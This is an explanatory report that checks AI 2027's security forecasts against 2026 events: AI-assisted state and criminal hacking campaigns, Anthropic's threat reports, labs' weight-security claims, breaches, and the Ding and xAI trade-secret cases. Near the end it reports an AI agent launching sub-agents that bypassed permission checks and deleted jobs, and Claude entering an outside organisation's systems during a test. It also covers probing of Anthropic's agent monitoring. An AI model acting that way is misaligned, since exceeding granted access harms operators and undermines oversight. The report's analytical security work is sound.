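Anthropic worded its attribution cautiously, calling it "consistent with public reporting" that connects the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian hacking group. One operator spoke Russian, and the methods and targets suited Russian state espionage. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that the US government has linked Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and that the Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The US finding is about Midnight Blizzard in general, so it supports the group's link to the Russian state but not the claim that these Claude accounts belonged to Midnight Blizzard.

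This case has better outside support than GTG-1002. Microsoft had described the hotel method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch, and Anthropic published technical indicators this time. Microsoft's findings support the account of the hotel attacks, but not the figures for how much of the work AI did, which only Anthropic could see.

In AI 2027, Russian spies gain little from American AI secrets, but GTG-20006 bought access to an American model and got something of direct military use from it.

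### Students in Changsha

Anthropic also described a Chinese-speaking team, GTG-10007, that probably works from Changsha. Two members were undergraduates in a school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. Anthropic identified the students as two operators among several, though some news accounts, including CyberScoop's, attribute the exploit work to them.

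The team had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, write code to exploit them and test that code on copies in a laboratory. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The team confirmed several flaws in one security product in its own laboratory, but Anthropic did not report that any manufacturer had confirmed them.

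The team targeted about 50 organisations. It took students' personal data from an education technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Thirteen AI agents also ran on a schedule to collect public material such as US military contract notices, and another program summarised it in the style of an intelligence report.

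The evidence for a state connection is weak. Anthropic called the work espionage and said that the collected material matched the priorities of state intelligence, but it did not say that a government had ordered or paid for it. It also found that the operators' hands-on break-ins targeted only victims in China, which fits ambitious students better than a foreign intelligence service. The team may have hoped to sell its findings or impress an employer.

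The case is more directly relevant to the forecasts of hacking ability. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release mainly because it could find zero-days, but GTG-10007 may have found a dozen in a month with publicly available Claude models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos or Fable models and pointed to their safeguards, although few people had access to Mythos.

### How far AI has closed the skill gap

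Anthropic concluded from these cases that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individuals, and that states and criminals now differed mainly in their goals, not their sophistication. To support this, it presented the state-linked cases alongside criminal and political ones.

| Operation | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Reach | Main confirmed result |
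|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Operators consistent with Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations targeted | Mail from at least eight organisations; 300,000 identity records |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking team with two undergraduates | About 50 targeted | Student data from a company; citizens' records from a government agency |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion | No total given | Data from thousands of organisations through one software supplier |
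| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | 42 targeted, at least 14 entered | 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including party donors and members |

The activist's campaign is the best evidence for the claim. The activist worked alone for a month using stolen access to AI models, had Claude write an exploit for an undocumented flaw in website software, and used it to break into at least four sites. The activist also built a search engine for finding supporters of a political movement by name and filled it with tens of millions of stolen records. Among the criminals, one ShinyHunters affiliate also did a job on a scale that used to take a team, collecting login tokens covering more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

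Anthropic did not test what the same people could have done without AI. It said that such campaigns needed many skilled operators a year earlier, which is a reasonable expert judgement, but it offered no measurements. It also chose these cases as its most notable and warned that they were not typical.

The people in these cases were not beginners either. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and the Changsha students were studying computing, one of them with industry experience. Anthropic does not describe anyone going from no skill to a successful attack, so the cases are better evidence that AI makes people with some hacking knowledge more productive than that it replaces their knowledge.

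The activist's and GTG-1002's success rates are hard to compare because nobody has tested the two against the same targets. The activist got into a third of the targets, which were political parties, think tanks, media and their suppliers. GTG-1002 attacked roughly 30 large companies and government agencies and got into at most four.

States also keep advantages that a chatbot can't supply. The Russian-linked group knew which hotel guests mattered and had uses for a drone maker's software. RAND also credits states with legal cover and long-established infrastructure. Espionage services want their victims never to find out, whereas the ShinyHunters affiliates tried to publicise what they had stolen because extortion depends on it. One ShinyHunters operator also left server addresses and passwords exposed. Anthropic's figures for speed and volume do not measure how long an intruder can stay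 hidden.

Anthropic placed GTG-20006 in the middle of its range of autonomy, with a person choosing each target, and put the ShinyHunters affiliates and the activist at the most autonomous end. The state-linked operators may have kept more control because a clumsy agent could ruin an operation, whereas a criminal can move on to the next victim. If so, autonomy is a poor measure of a hacker's skill. Anthropic noted that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step.

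The company's more careful passages support a narrower claim. It found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique, and it said the change was in the economics of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) summarised the finding as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Lower costs help states as well as criminals, so the gap between them in labour could shrink while the gap in what they can achieve stays wide.

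The cases also fit Dean's forecast that AI would not yet be able to run a month-long operation alone at the end of 2026. The activist's campaign lasted a month, but the activist directed it. The times Anthropic reported, such as three hours to take over a victim's cloud systems, can't be placed on Dean's scale because nobody recorded how long a human team would have taken.

### What 832 banned accounts show

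Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, avoid relying on a few striking cases by studying 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, which gave 13,873 observations. They then scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding together ratings of how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted.

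Most of the accounts that Anthropic banned and could describe in detail used AI to prepare for attacks. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 accounts (67.3%) used AI to write malware, while 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network after breaking in. GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 therefore belong to a small minority even among these accounts.

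The most quoted result is that the share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. A change that large is unlikely to be chance, but it could have causes other than more dangerous attackers. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may have contributed. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so as Anthropic got better at following what users did inside a victim's network, more accounts with that kind of activity would have entered the sample.

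The accounts' behaviour changed much less than their scores. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the mix of common techniques stayed nearly the same. Searches for user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. Modest shifts like these can move many accounts across a cut-off if they were already close to it, so the jump from 33% to 56% probably exaggerates the change. The study's claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing does not follow from these figures, because the accounts are a selected subset of those that Anthropic banned.

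The data offer some support for the claim about skill. Anthropic found that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. But the score measures how worrying a user's activity was, and Guru and colleagues said it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. An unskilled person can ask for the same things as an expert and get much less out of the answers. Anthropic also didn't publish how many of the 832 accounts had links to a state.

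### What threat reports are good for

A threat report can establish that something happened and roughly when. Counting these reports doesn't give the rate at which states use AI for hacking, because a case has to pass through several filters before it becomes public.

A company sees only the use of its own models. The Chinese-language accounts that OpenAI banned in October 2025 were also researching how to automate phishing with DeepSeek, and OpenAI could not tell whether they had gone ahead. The February 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* noted that attackers may use different models at different stages. Companies can therefore report quite different things about the same period. In February 2026, three months after Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had seen a tool advertised for running autonomous agents but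 no evidence of such abilities in use.

A company can also report only the activity it notices. In June 2025 OpenAI caught a Russian-speaking malware developer who had opened a new account for almost every small change to the code. Anyone who did this more carefully and escaped detection would not appear in a report. Much of the activity also looks innocent, since translating an email or fixing a script is ordinary work for most customers. Companies can therefore miss hackers or mistake legitimate customers for them.

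The company then decides what to publish. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), its threat report for June 2026, covers two Chinese propaganda campaigns and no hacking, but that does not mean state hackers had stopped using ChatGPT. Anthropic published its study of 832 accounts in the same month.

Open-weight models leave the largest gap in these reports, because someone who runs one on their own machines has no account to ban and sends no requests that the developer can read. APT28 used an open model through an online service, which investigators learned by examining the malware. They might have learned less if the group had run the model on its own servers. OpenAI has reported that China's covert online campaigns against critics emphasise running Chinese open models locally. In *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the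 attacker risk model* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects the most capable attackers to avoid monitored services, so the data probably understate what they do. But the published cases overstate what typical attackers do, because companies select the notable ones.

Some cases rest on more than one source. CERT-UA reported APT28's malware, the security firms Volexity and Proofpoint had tracked the group behind the Taiwan phishing, and Microsoft described the hotel attacks. In each case, outsiders found traces on the victims' side that matched what the AI company saw on its own side. These traces are much better evidence that the operations happened than of how much the AI contributed.

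Official assessments start from the victims, so they aren't limited to one company's customers, but the agencies have not published a rate of AI use either. The NCSC's annual count of incidents does not show how many involved AI. Horne thinks AI has increased the scale of attacks without creating new kinds, which agrees with Anthropic's narrower claim about cost but not its broader one about skill. In the United States, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory in the week of Anthropic's September report, but it dealt with Chinese companies copying American models, not hacking with them.

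Mishcon de Reya cited Verizon's annual study of breaches in support of Anthropic's findings. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, and this overtook stolen passwords as the leading cause. AI could have contributed to the rise, but Verizon's percentages cover every breach in its data, whether or not the attackers used AI. Victims often can't tell from the traces left behind whether a person or a model chose the commands.

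## AI companies' security claims and their disclosed breaches

A foreign spy who opens a customer account, as GTG-1002's operators did, doesn't have to get past any of the defences that RAND's security levels (SLs) describe. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading American company would be at SL2 in early 2026, and that the server holding its best model's weights would be at SL3 by the middle of the year. Both predictions are now due. No leading company appears to have published a RAND rating of its own security, so the best place to start is the attackers each company tries to keep out.

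### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic has published the most detail. It protects its strongest models with safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These cover misuse by customers as well as theft, and Anthropic chose their scope to suit the dangers it was most worried about. ASL-3 is a different standard from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its security for model weights protected against "most non-state attackers". It excluded from scope state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days, and sophisticated insiders.

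| Attacker | Covered by SL3 | Covered by Anthropic's ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading criminal groups | Yes | Yes, apart from the ten or so strongest non-state groups |
| Industrial spies | Yes | Yes |
| Employees who cannot get access to systems that process weights | Yes | Yes |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | Yes | No |
| State programmes aimed at the company | No | No |

The fourth row matters most. Anthropic counted insiders as "sophisticated" if they had standing access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access, so a researcher with the right permissions would qualify without knowing anything about hacking. RAND's third class of attack includes such people, and Dean thought they were the main reason that leading companies were still at level 2. So by its own account, Anthropic was not claiming SL3.

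Anthropic may still stop many of these insiders. It requires a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights, which makes theft harder for anyone acting alone. Putting an attacker out of scope means the company offers no assurance against them, but its defences may still work.

Anthropic widened the insider exclusion in May 2025, the same month it first deployed a model under ASL-3. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Anthropic was mainly worried that many people would use an unguarded model to make chemical or biological weapons. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets a model past its safeguards, than from theft, and that the few employees who could steal a model therefore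 added little to the risk. For AI systems that automate research, it was worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

This reasoning makes sense for those dangers but not for the one in *AI 2027*. There, a single state steals a single copy and uses it to speed up its own research, so one employee is enough.

### Limits on outgoing data

One of the ten security controls listed in Anthropic's February report is a limit on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, so Anthropic had introduced some version of it before the scenario's date of mid-2026. Dean considered this measure the main challenge of level 3.

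Anthropic did not publish the limit. A cap of 100 megabytes a second would be strict for a data centre, but an 8-terabyte file could still get out in about 22 hours. For the theft to take Dean's two months, the cap on all routes combined would have to be about 65 times lower. With a higher cap, the company would have to notice the transfer and stop it. Anthropic claimed only that its limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect.

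Several other controls make stolen passwords less useful. Staff log in with physical security keys, which a fake login page can't copy. Only approved company devices can reach the systems that hold weights. Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks, even when the credentials are valid. These are sensible priorities because many break-ins start with phishing or a stolen login.

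On paper, Anthropic was between SL2 and SL3 in early 2026. This agrees well with Dean's figures for OpenBrain, whose weight security rises from 2.7 to 3.3 during the year.

### The hardening of spring 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, gives three causes. Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Employees were using AI agents on a scale that the company's access controls and monitoring were not built for. New computing infrastructure was also arriving quickly.

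The company made security its first priority, ahead of research where necessary. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Some researchers temporarily moved from model training to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

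Anthropic also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to weights. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which is stronger than limiting its speed, though it must keep some approved routes open to serve its models.

The timing is close to the scenario's, but Anthropic accepted a slowdown for several months, which OpenBrain mostly refuses to do. Anthropic's stated reasons were also less about a lead over China, the motive Dean expected, than about Mythos Preview being a target and the risks of the company's own agents.

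The hardening did not change which attackers Anthropic claimed to stop. Its next risk report, published on 14 August, covered the period to 15 July. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new zero-day attacks were still out of scope. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer, itself included, could stop such state attackers.

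The August report lists ten controls and withholds caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. In February, Anthropic marked a redaction on only one control, the requirement for a second employee's approval. Anthropic may have found more weaknesses since then, or it may have described more of them in the private version.

Anthropic also expected securing its model weights to get harder. It was spreading its work across more computing providers, some with weaker security than others, and its models were improving faster than its defences. It reasoned that stealing the weights would become more attractive if it stopped customers from abusing its models.

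The prediction of SL3 by mid-2026 was therefore about half right for Anthropic. The company had strengthened its defences against outsiders at about the predicted time, probably to near SL3, but it gave no assurance against insiders, whom SL3 also covers. Since real progress has run at 65 to 75% of the scenario's pace, a company that reached SL3 around the end of 2026 would still fit AI 2027's broader picture.

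### From commitments to recommendations

Anthropic's original scaling policy, written in September 2023, committed the company to stricter safeguards, including stricter protection against theft, if a model passed a certain level of ability. Anthropic described the policy this way when replacing it in February 2026.

The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate the work of large teams of top researchers. It directs this recommendation at the whole industry, arguing that if one company paused to meet such a standard while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

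It still promises to delay development in some circumstances. If it had clear evidence that it was well ahead of its competitors in building a highly capable model, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained. It would also delay if its competitors could all make such an argument and it could not.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic considered it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, meant to harden it broadly against theft and tampering, by 1 July 2027. If both dates hold, Anthropic's models could be automating research for several months before the company finishes this work. *AI 2027* puts the theft of Agent-2 in February 2027, inside that period.

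Anthropic is also testing the isolation that SL5 would require. In May it doubted that networks cut off from the outside were feasible within one to two years, and it postponed the project from May to September to concentrate on ordinary hardening. By October it had built prototypes, without matching physical security, to see how much an isolated network would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain reaches SL5 for its weights at the end of 2027, after a top-priority government effort that takes about a year. Anthropic did not commit in its October plans to reaching SL5 by any date, and it warned that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

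### What the other developers promise

The other large American developers have published less about which thieves they expect. Their 2025 frameworks are hard to compare because each company set its own standard.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required stronger security controls for more dangerous models. If a model reached the "Critical" level, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified controls to match. GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating for cyber describes what the model can do, and outsiders can't tell from the rating alone how hard the model would be to steal.

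Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly and recommends a security level for each dangerous ability that a model might reach. These levels are targets and don't show Google's current level, so they are not evidence for or against Dean's guess that Google might already be at level 3.

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against hacking and theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. With those qualifiers, it would be hard to show that Meta had broken the promise. xAI's framework of the same year set a standard of preventing motivated non-state attackers from stealing critical information about its models. Read literally, this is more ambitious than Anthropic's standard, which makes an exception for the strongest criminal groups, but xAI published far less about how it would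 meet its standard.

These documents can't confirm that any of the four companies reached SL3 by mid-2026. They also don't rule it out.

### Who has checked

No auditor appears to have published a RAND level for any AI company by December 2026. The available ratings are guesses by people with relevant experience. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) put most companies between levels 2 and 3. He had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and called this his "informed guess", adding that the level probably varied a good deal by company. Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for the end of 2024.

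Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports, but reviewers have not yet published an assessment of how well it secures its model weights. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers a different part of the February report. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, which shows that an outside reviewer with access to private material can disagree with the company. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) noted that the trust that oversees Anthropic has the power to request a review of the whole August report but had not done so, and he thought it should next time.

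According to rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time it published its August report. The exercise was the closest thing to an independent security test, but it did not measure whether a thief could get the model weights.

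Anthropic says it has tried to align its security programme broadly with SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used standards. Auditors for these standards check whether a company has suitable controls and follows them. Such an audit can find serious faults, but it doesn't estimate the chance that a million-dollar criminal operation would succeed.

To award a level, an auditor would also need an agreed test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes work on a standard for SL5 that covers computer, physical, insider and supply-chain security. Such a standard could start from RAND's list of 38 ways to attack a company's weights, but the list doesn't explain how an auditor would show that a company meets Dean's test of stopping 95% of attacks.

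### Breaches and exposures

The best-documented cases involve suppliers, contractors and settings that someone left wrong.

| Incident | Cause | Who gained access to what | Discovery | Weights reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | A database open to the internet without a password | Anyone who found it could read chat logs and secret keys | Wiz, an outside security firm | None reported |
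| OpenAI's supplier Mixpanel, November 2025 | A break-in at the supplier | An attacker copied names, email addresses and rough locations of some API customers | Mixpanel | No |
| Anthropic's data vendors, May 2025 to April 2026 | A setting that turned off filters against biological weapons | About 50,000 contractors could use models without those filters | Anthropic, after eleven months | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A flaw in a vendor's data platform | Contractors could use the restricted model for about two weeks | Not reported | No |

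Wiz found the DeepSeek database within days of the company becoming famous. It held more than a million lines of logs, which a visitor could have read or changed. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz contacted the company. An amateur could have found and accessed the database too, so it did not meet even SL1. Dean's rating of 0 for DeepCent at the end of 2024 looks fair by this measure, though we can't tell from this case how DeepSeek protected anything else.

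The Mixpanel theft probably required a class-two attacker at most. Mixpanel, which supplied OpenAI with website analytics, traced the theft to a text-message phishing campaign. OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel. The attacker did not enter OpenAI's own systems, and the stolen data did not include passwords, API keys or conversations. The data would mainly have been useful for writing convincing phishing messages to OpenAI's customers.

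The Mythos Preview case is more serious because Anthropic had held that model back for fear of what hackers might do with it. People working for data-labelling firms, which Anthropic pays to rate and write examples for its models, used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key. An API key is a code that lets software use a model. rud.is reports that Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day.

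These contractors are hard to place in one of RAND's classes. They seem to have spent little money, which suggests the first or second class, but they started with legitimate access to a vendor's systems, as insiders do. They could use the model but didn't get a copy of it, so the incident isn't evidence that Anthropic's weight security failed. It does show a weakness in limiting a dangerous model to trusted partners, since the people who reached it worked for neither Anthropic nor its chosen partners.

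The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the missing filters as the most serious matter in the August report, though no attacker was involved. For almost a year, Anthropic ran all its traffic from human feedback vendors, around 133 million exchanges, without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the stored transcripts with another model, which flagged 62, not counting deliberate tests. The company found no worrying misuse among them.

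In another incident from the August report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete its own work and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to check. Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have blocked this, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or every use of sensitive clusters, a gap that a disloyal employee could also exploit.

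### What a clean record can prove

None of these incidents shows that a company fell short of SL2 or SL3 for its weights, because as far as anyone has reported, no one reached any weights. Only a breach of the weights by an attacker no stronger than the level is meant to stop could show that. Even then, a single theft after hundreds of attempts would be weaker evidence than a theft on the first try.

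The absence of a known theft is much weaker evidence that a company's security is good. Suppose one company stops 95% of third-class attacks and another stops only 70%. After two attempts, the first company has a 90% chance of having lost nothing, and the second still has a 49% chance. After ten attempts, the chances are about 60% and 3%, so a clean record would help distinguish the two companies. Companies do not publish how many serious attempts they face, and some may have faced none.

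A company may also have a clean public record because it has not noticed a theft. Ladish argued that most attacks by states go undetected, because many of the targets in leaked US National Security Agency records never appeared in public disclosures. AI companies have also been slow to notice other problems that would be easier to spot than a careful thief. The filters were missing for eleven months, and the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview lasted about two weeks. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, pointed to a third case in a letter to Anthropic. Claude got into an outside organisation's systems during a test in April 2026, and Anthropic did not find out for about three months. It began to review its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

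Breaches at larger companies give some reason to doubt that SL3 is common. Ladish gives Lapsus$, a loosely organised group that included teenagers, as an example of an attacker that SL3 should stop. In 2022 it got into Nvidia, Microsoft and the login company Okta, mostly by deceiving people. It took source code from Microsoft and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 Nvidia employees. Source code is much smaller than a frontier model's weights, so limits on outgoing data would have done less to protect it. But all three companies had more security experience than most AI companies have, and the attackers didn't need zero-days.

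### Chinese companies and models anyone can download

Dean forecast that DeepCent's security for weights would rise from level 1 to level 3 during 2026, driven by the Chinese government's fear of sabotage rather than a wish to protect a commercial advantage.

The forecast makes little sense for a model whose weights the developer publishes, because nobody needs to steal them and a security level for them has no meaning. A strong example by August 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A blogger at rud.is thought it as capable as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic still offers only by invitation, though no test supports that opinion and it may be too generous. Even if GLM-5.3 does not match the best American system, its release shows that a leading Chinese developer still preferred openness to secrecy.

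The level could still apply to models that Chinese companies have trained but not released, because Dean's definition covers a company's best model, which may be ahead of anything it has released. There seems to be no public evidence of how well Chinese companies guard those models, so this part of the forecast cannot be checked.

Dean's scale also measures the wrong thing for his own argument. A government that fears sabotage wants to stop outsiders from damaging its training runs or corrupting its data. A company could publish every finished model and still need strong defences around the computers that train the next one. Limits on outgoing data would do little to stop an intruder who wants to cause that kind of damage.

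He expected little secrecy about methods either. His figures put DeepCent's secrets at level 1 or below through 2026, although the accompanying text describes China's "minimal secrecy" as level 2. At either level, Chinese companies would keep sharing much of what they learned. The continued release of strong Chinese models fits that expectation much better than it fits level 3 security for weights.

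## Stolen secrets and copied models

In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence steals OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets gradually over years, then takes its best model's weights in one operation in February 2027. That date has not arrived, but on the scenario's timeline the gradual theft should already be happening. Courts and companies have documented several ways know-how left American AI companies, mostly through engineers who wanted to start a business or change jobs and rival companies that wanted a better model. In the best-known court case, prosecutors alleged that the thief meant to benefit China's government, but the judge ruled that they had not proved it.

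### A Google engineer's plans in China

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer, working to make graphics chips (GPUs) run efficiently in the data centres where Google trains its AI models. From May 2022 he copied confidential files to a personal account. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 of them in the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The files described Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, its GPU systems, a custom networking card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges do not mention model weights.

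| Date | Ding's copying | His business in China |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Starts uploading files | |
| June 2022 | Uploads continue until the next spring | Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, offers him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | | Stays in China and meets investors for Rongshu |
| May 2023 | Last upload in the series | Has founded his own company, Zhisuan, and applies to a start-up programme, MiraclePlus |
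| November 2023 | | Presents Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
| December 2023 | Uploads more files, then downloads the stolen ones to his own computer | Applies to a government talent programme in Shanghai |

Google recorded file transfers and had an alarm for employees whose logins and door badges placed them in two locations at once. Ding changed the format of the files before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection, and a colleague scanned his badge in the US while he was in China. Google noticed one of the December uploads. Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google found the earlier uploads about three weeks later, after learning that he had presented himself to investors as Zhisuan's chief executive. By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload.

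On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". Prosecutors cited a presentation in which Ding quoted Chinese policies on AI, an internal memo about selling to government bodies, and his application to a talent programme, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power. None of this shows that an official asked him to steal anything.

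Before his trial, Ding argued that he could not face an espionage charge without a government sponsor. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). Prosecutors only had to prove that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, not that an official had asked for it. But even then, Chhabria found it "dubious" that Ding wanted to benefit China's government rather than himself.

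On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. In a passage quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he ruled that the evidence was too weak for May 2022 to April 2023, when Ding copied most of the files. The documents about government customers and the talent programme date from late 2023. In another passage, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that Ding meant to give it secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

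The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* described the ruling as a finding that prosecutors never proved Ding was working for China. Prosecutors only had to meet a lower standard than that, and they failed to. The case is therefore poor evidence of state espionage, although a lack of proof beyond reasonable doubt doesn't show that Ding had no such motive.

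The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release, more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage convictions, and Ding has appealed his conviction, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* noted.

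On 19 October, before the appeals were decided, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in or benefiting from the theft, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. MiraclePlus denied having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Prosecutors had alleged that Ding gave 7% of Zhisuan to a company affiliated with MiraclePlus in exchange for capital, so the denial may depend on the distinction between MiraclePlus and its affiliate.

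The case only partly resembles the espionage in *AI 2027*. It shows that an employee could take an American company's AI secrets to China for more than a year without anyone noticing. But US prosecutors charged Ding a year before the scenario came out, so its authors could have known about the case. Dean's forecast of compromised staff doesn't cover him either, because it includes only spies and people under coercion. In Chhabria's view, Ding was neither and stole the secrets to build a company.

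### xAI and its former engineer

In its *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August, Elon Musk's AI company xAI accused Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, of taking trade secrets about its Grok models to use at OpenAI. The dispute does not involve a foreign government.

Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claim that Li sold about $7 million of the company's shares and quit three days later. xAI also claims that when it confronted him, he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets and tried to hide it. None of the court decisions reported so far has ruled on whether these claims are true.

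On 2 September, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from any role in generative AI at OpenAI, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) reported. Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary order, but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. By then the accusation had grown to the theft of xAI's "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

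xAI also sued OpenAI that September and lost. OpenAI argued in OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI itself acquired, used or even knew about the secrets. Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, not to any misconduct by OpenAI, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI amended its complaint, and on 15 June she dismissed it for good. According to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, or that Li disclosed secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

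Lin's reasoning also matters for espionage. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Companies hire experienced people partly for what they know, and a court can't easily separate general skill from a particular secret. A foreign company that openly recruits researchers could learn a good deal from them, and prosecutors would find it hard to call that theft.

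If xAI's account is right, one employee also defeated its 2025 standard of keeping out motivated non-state attackers.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

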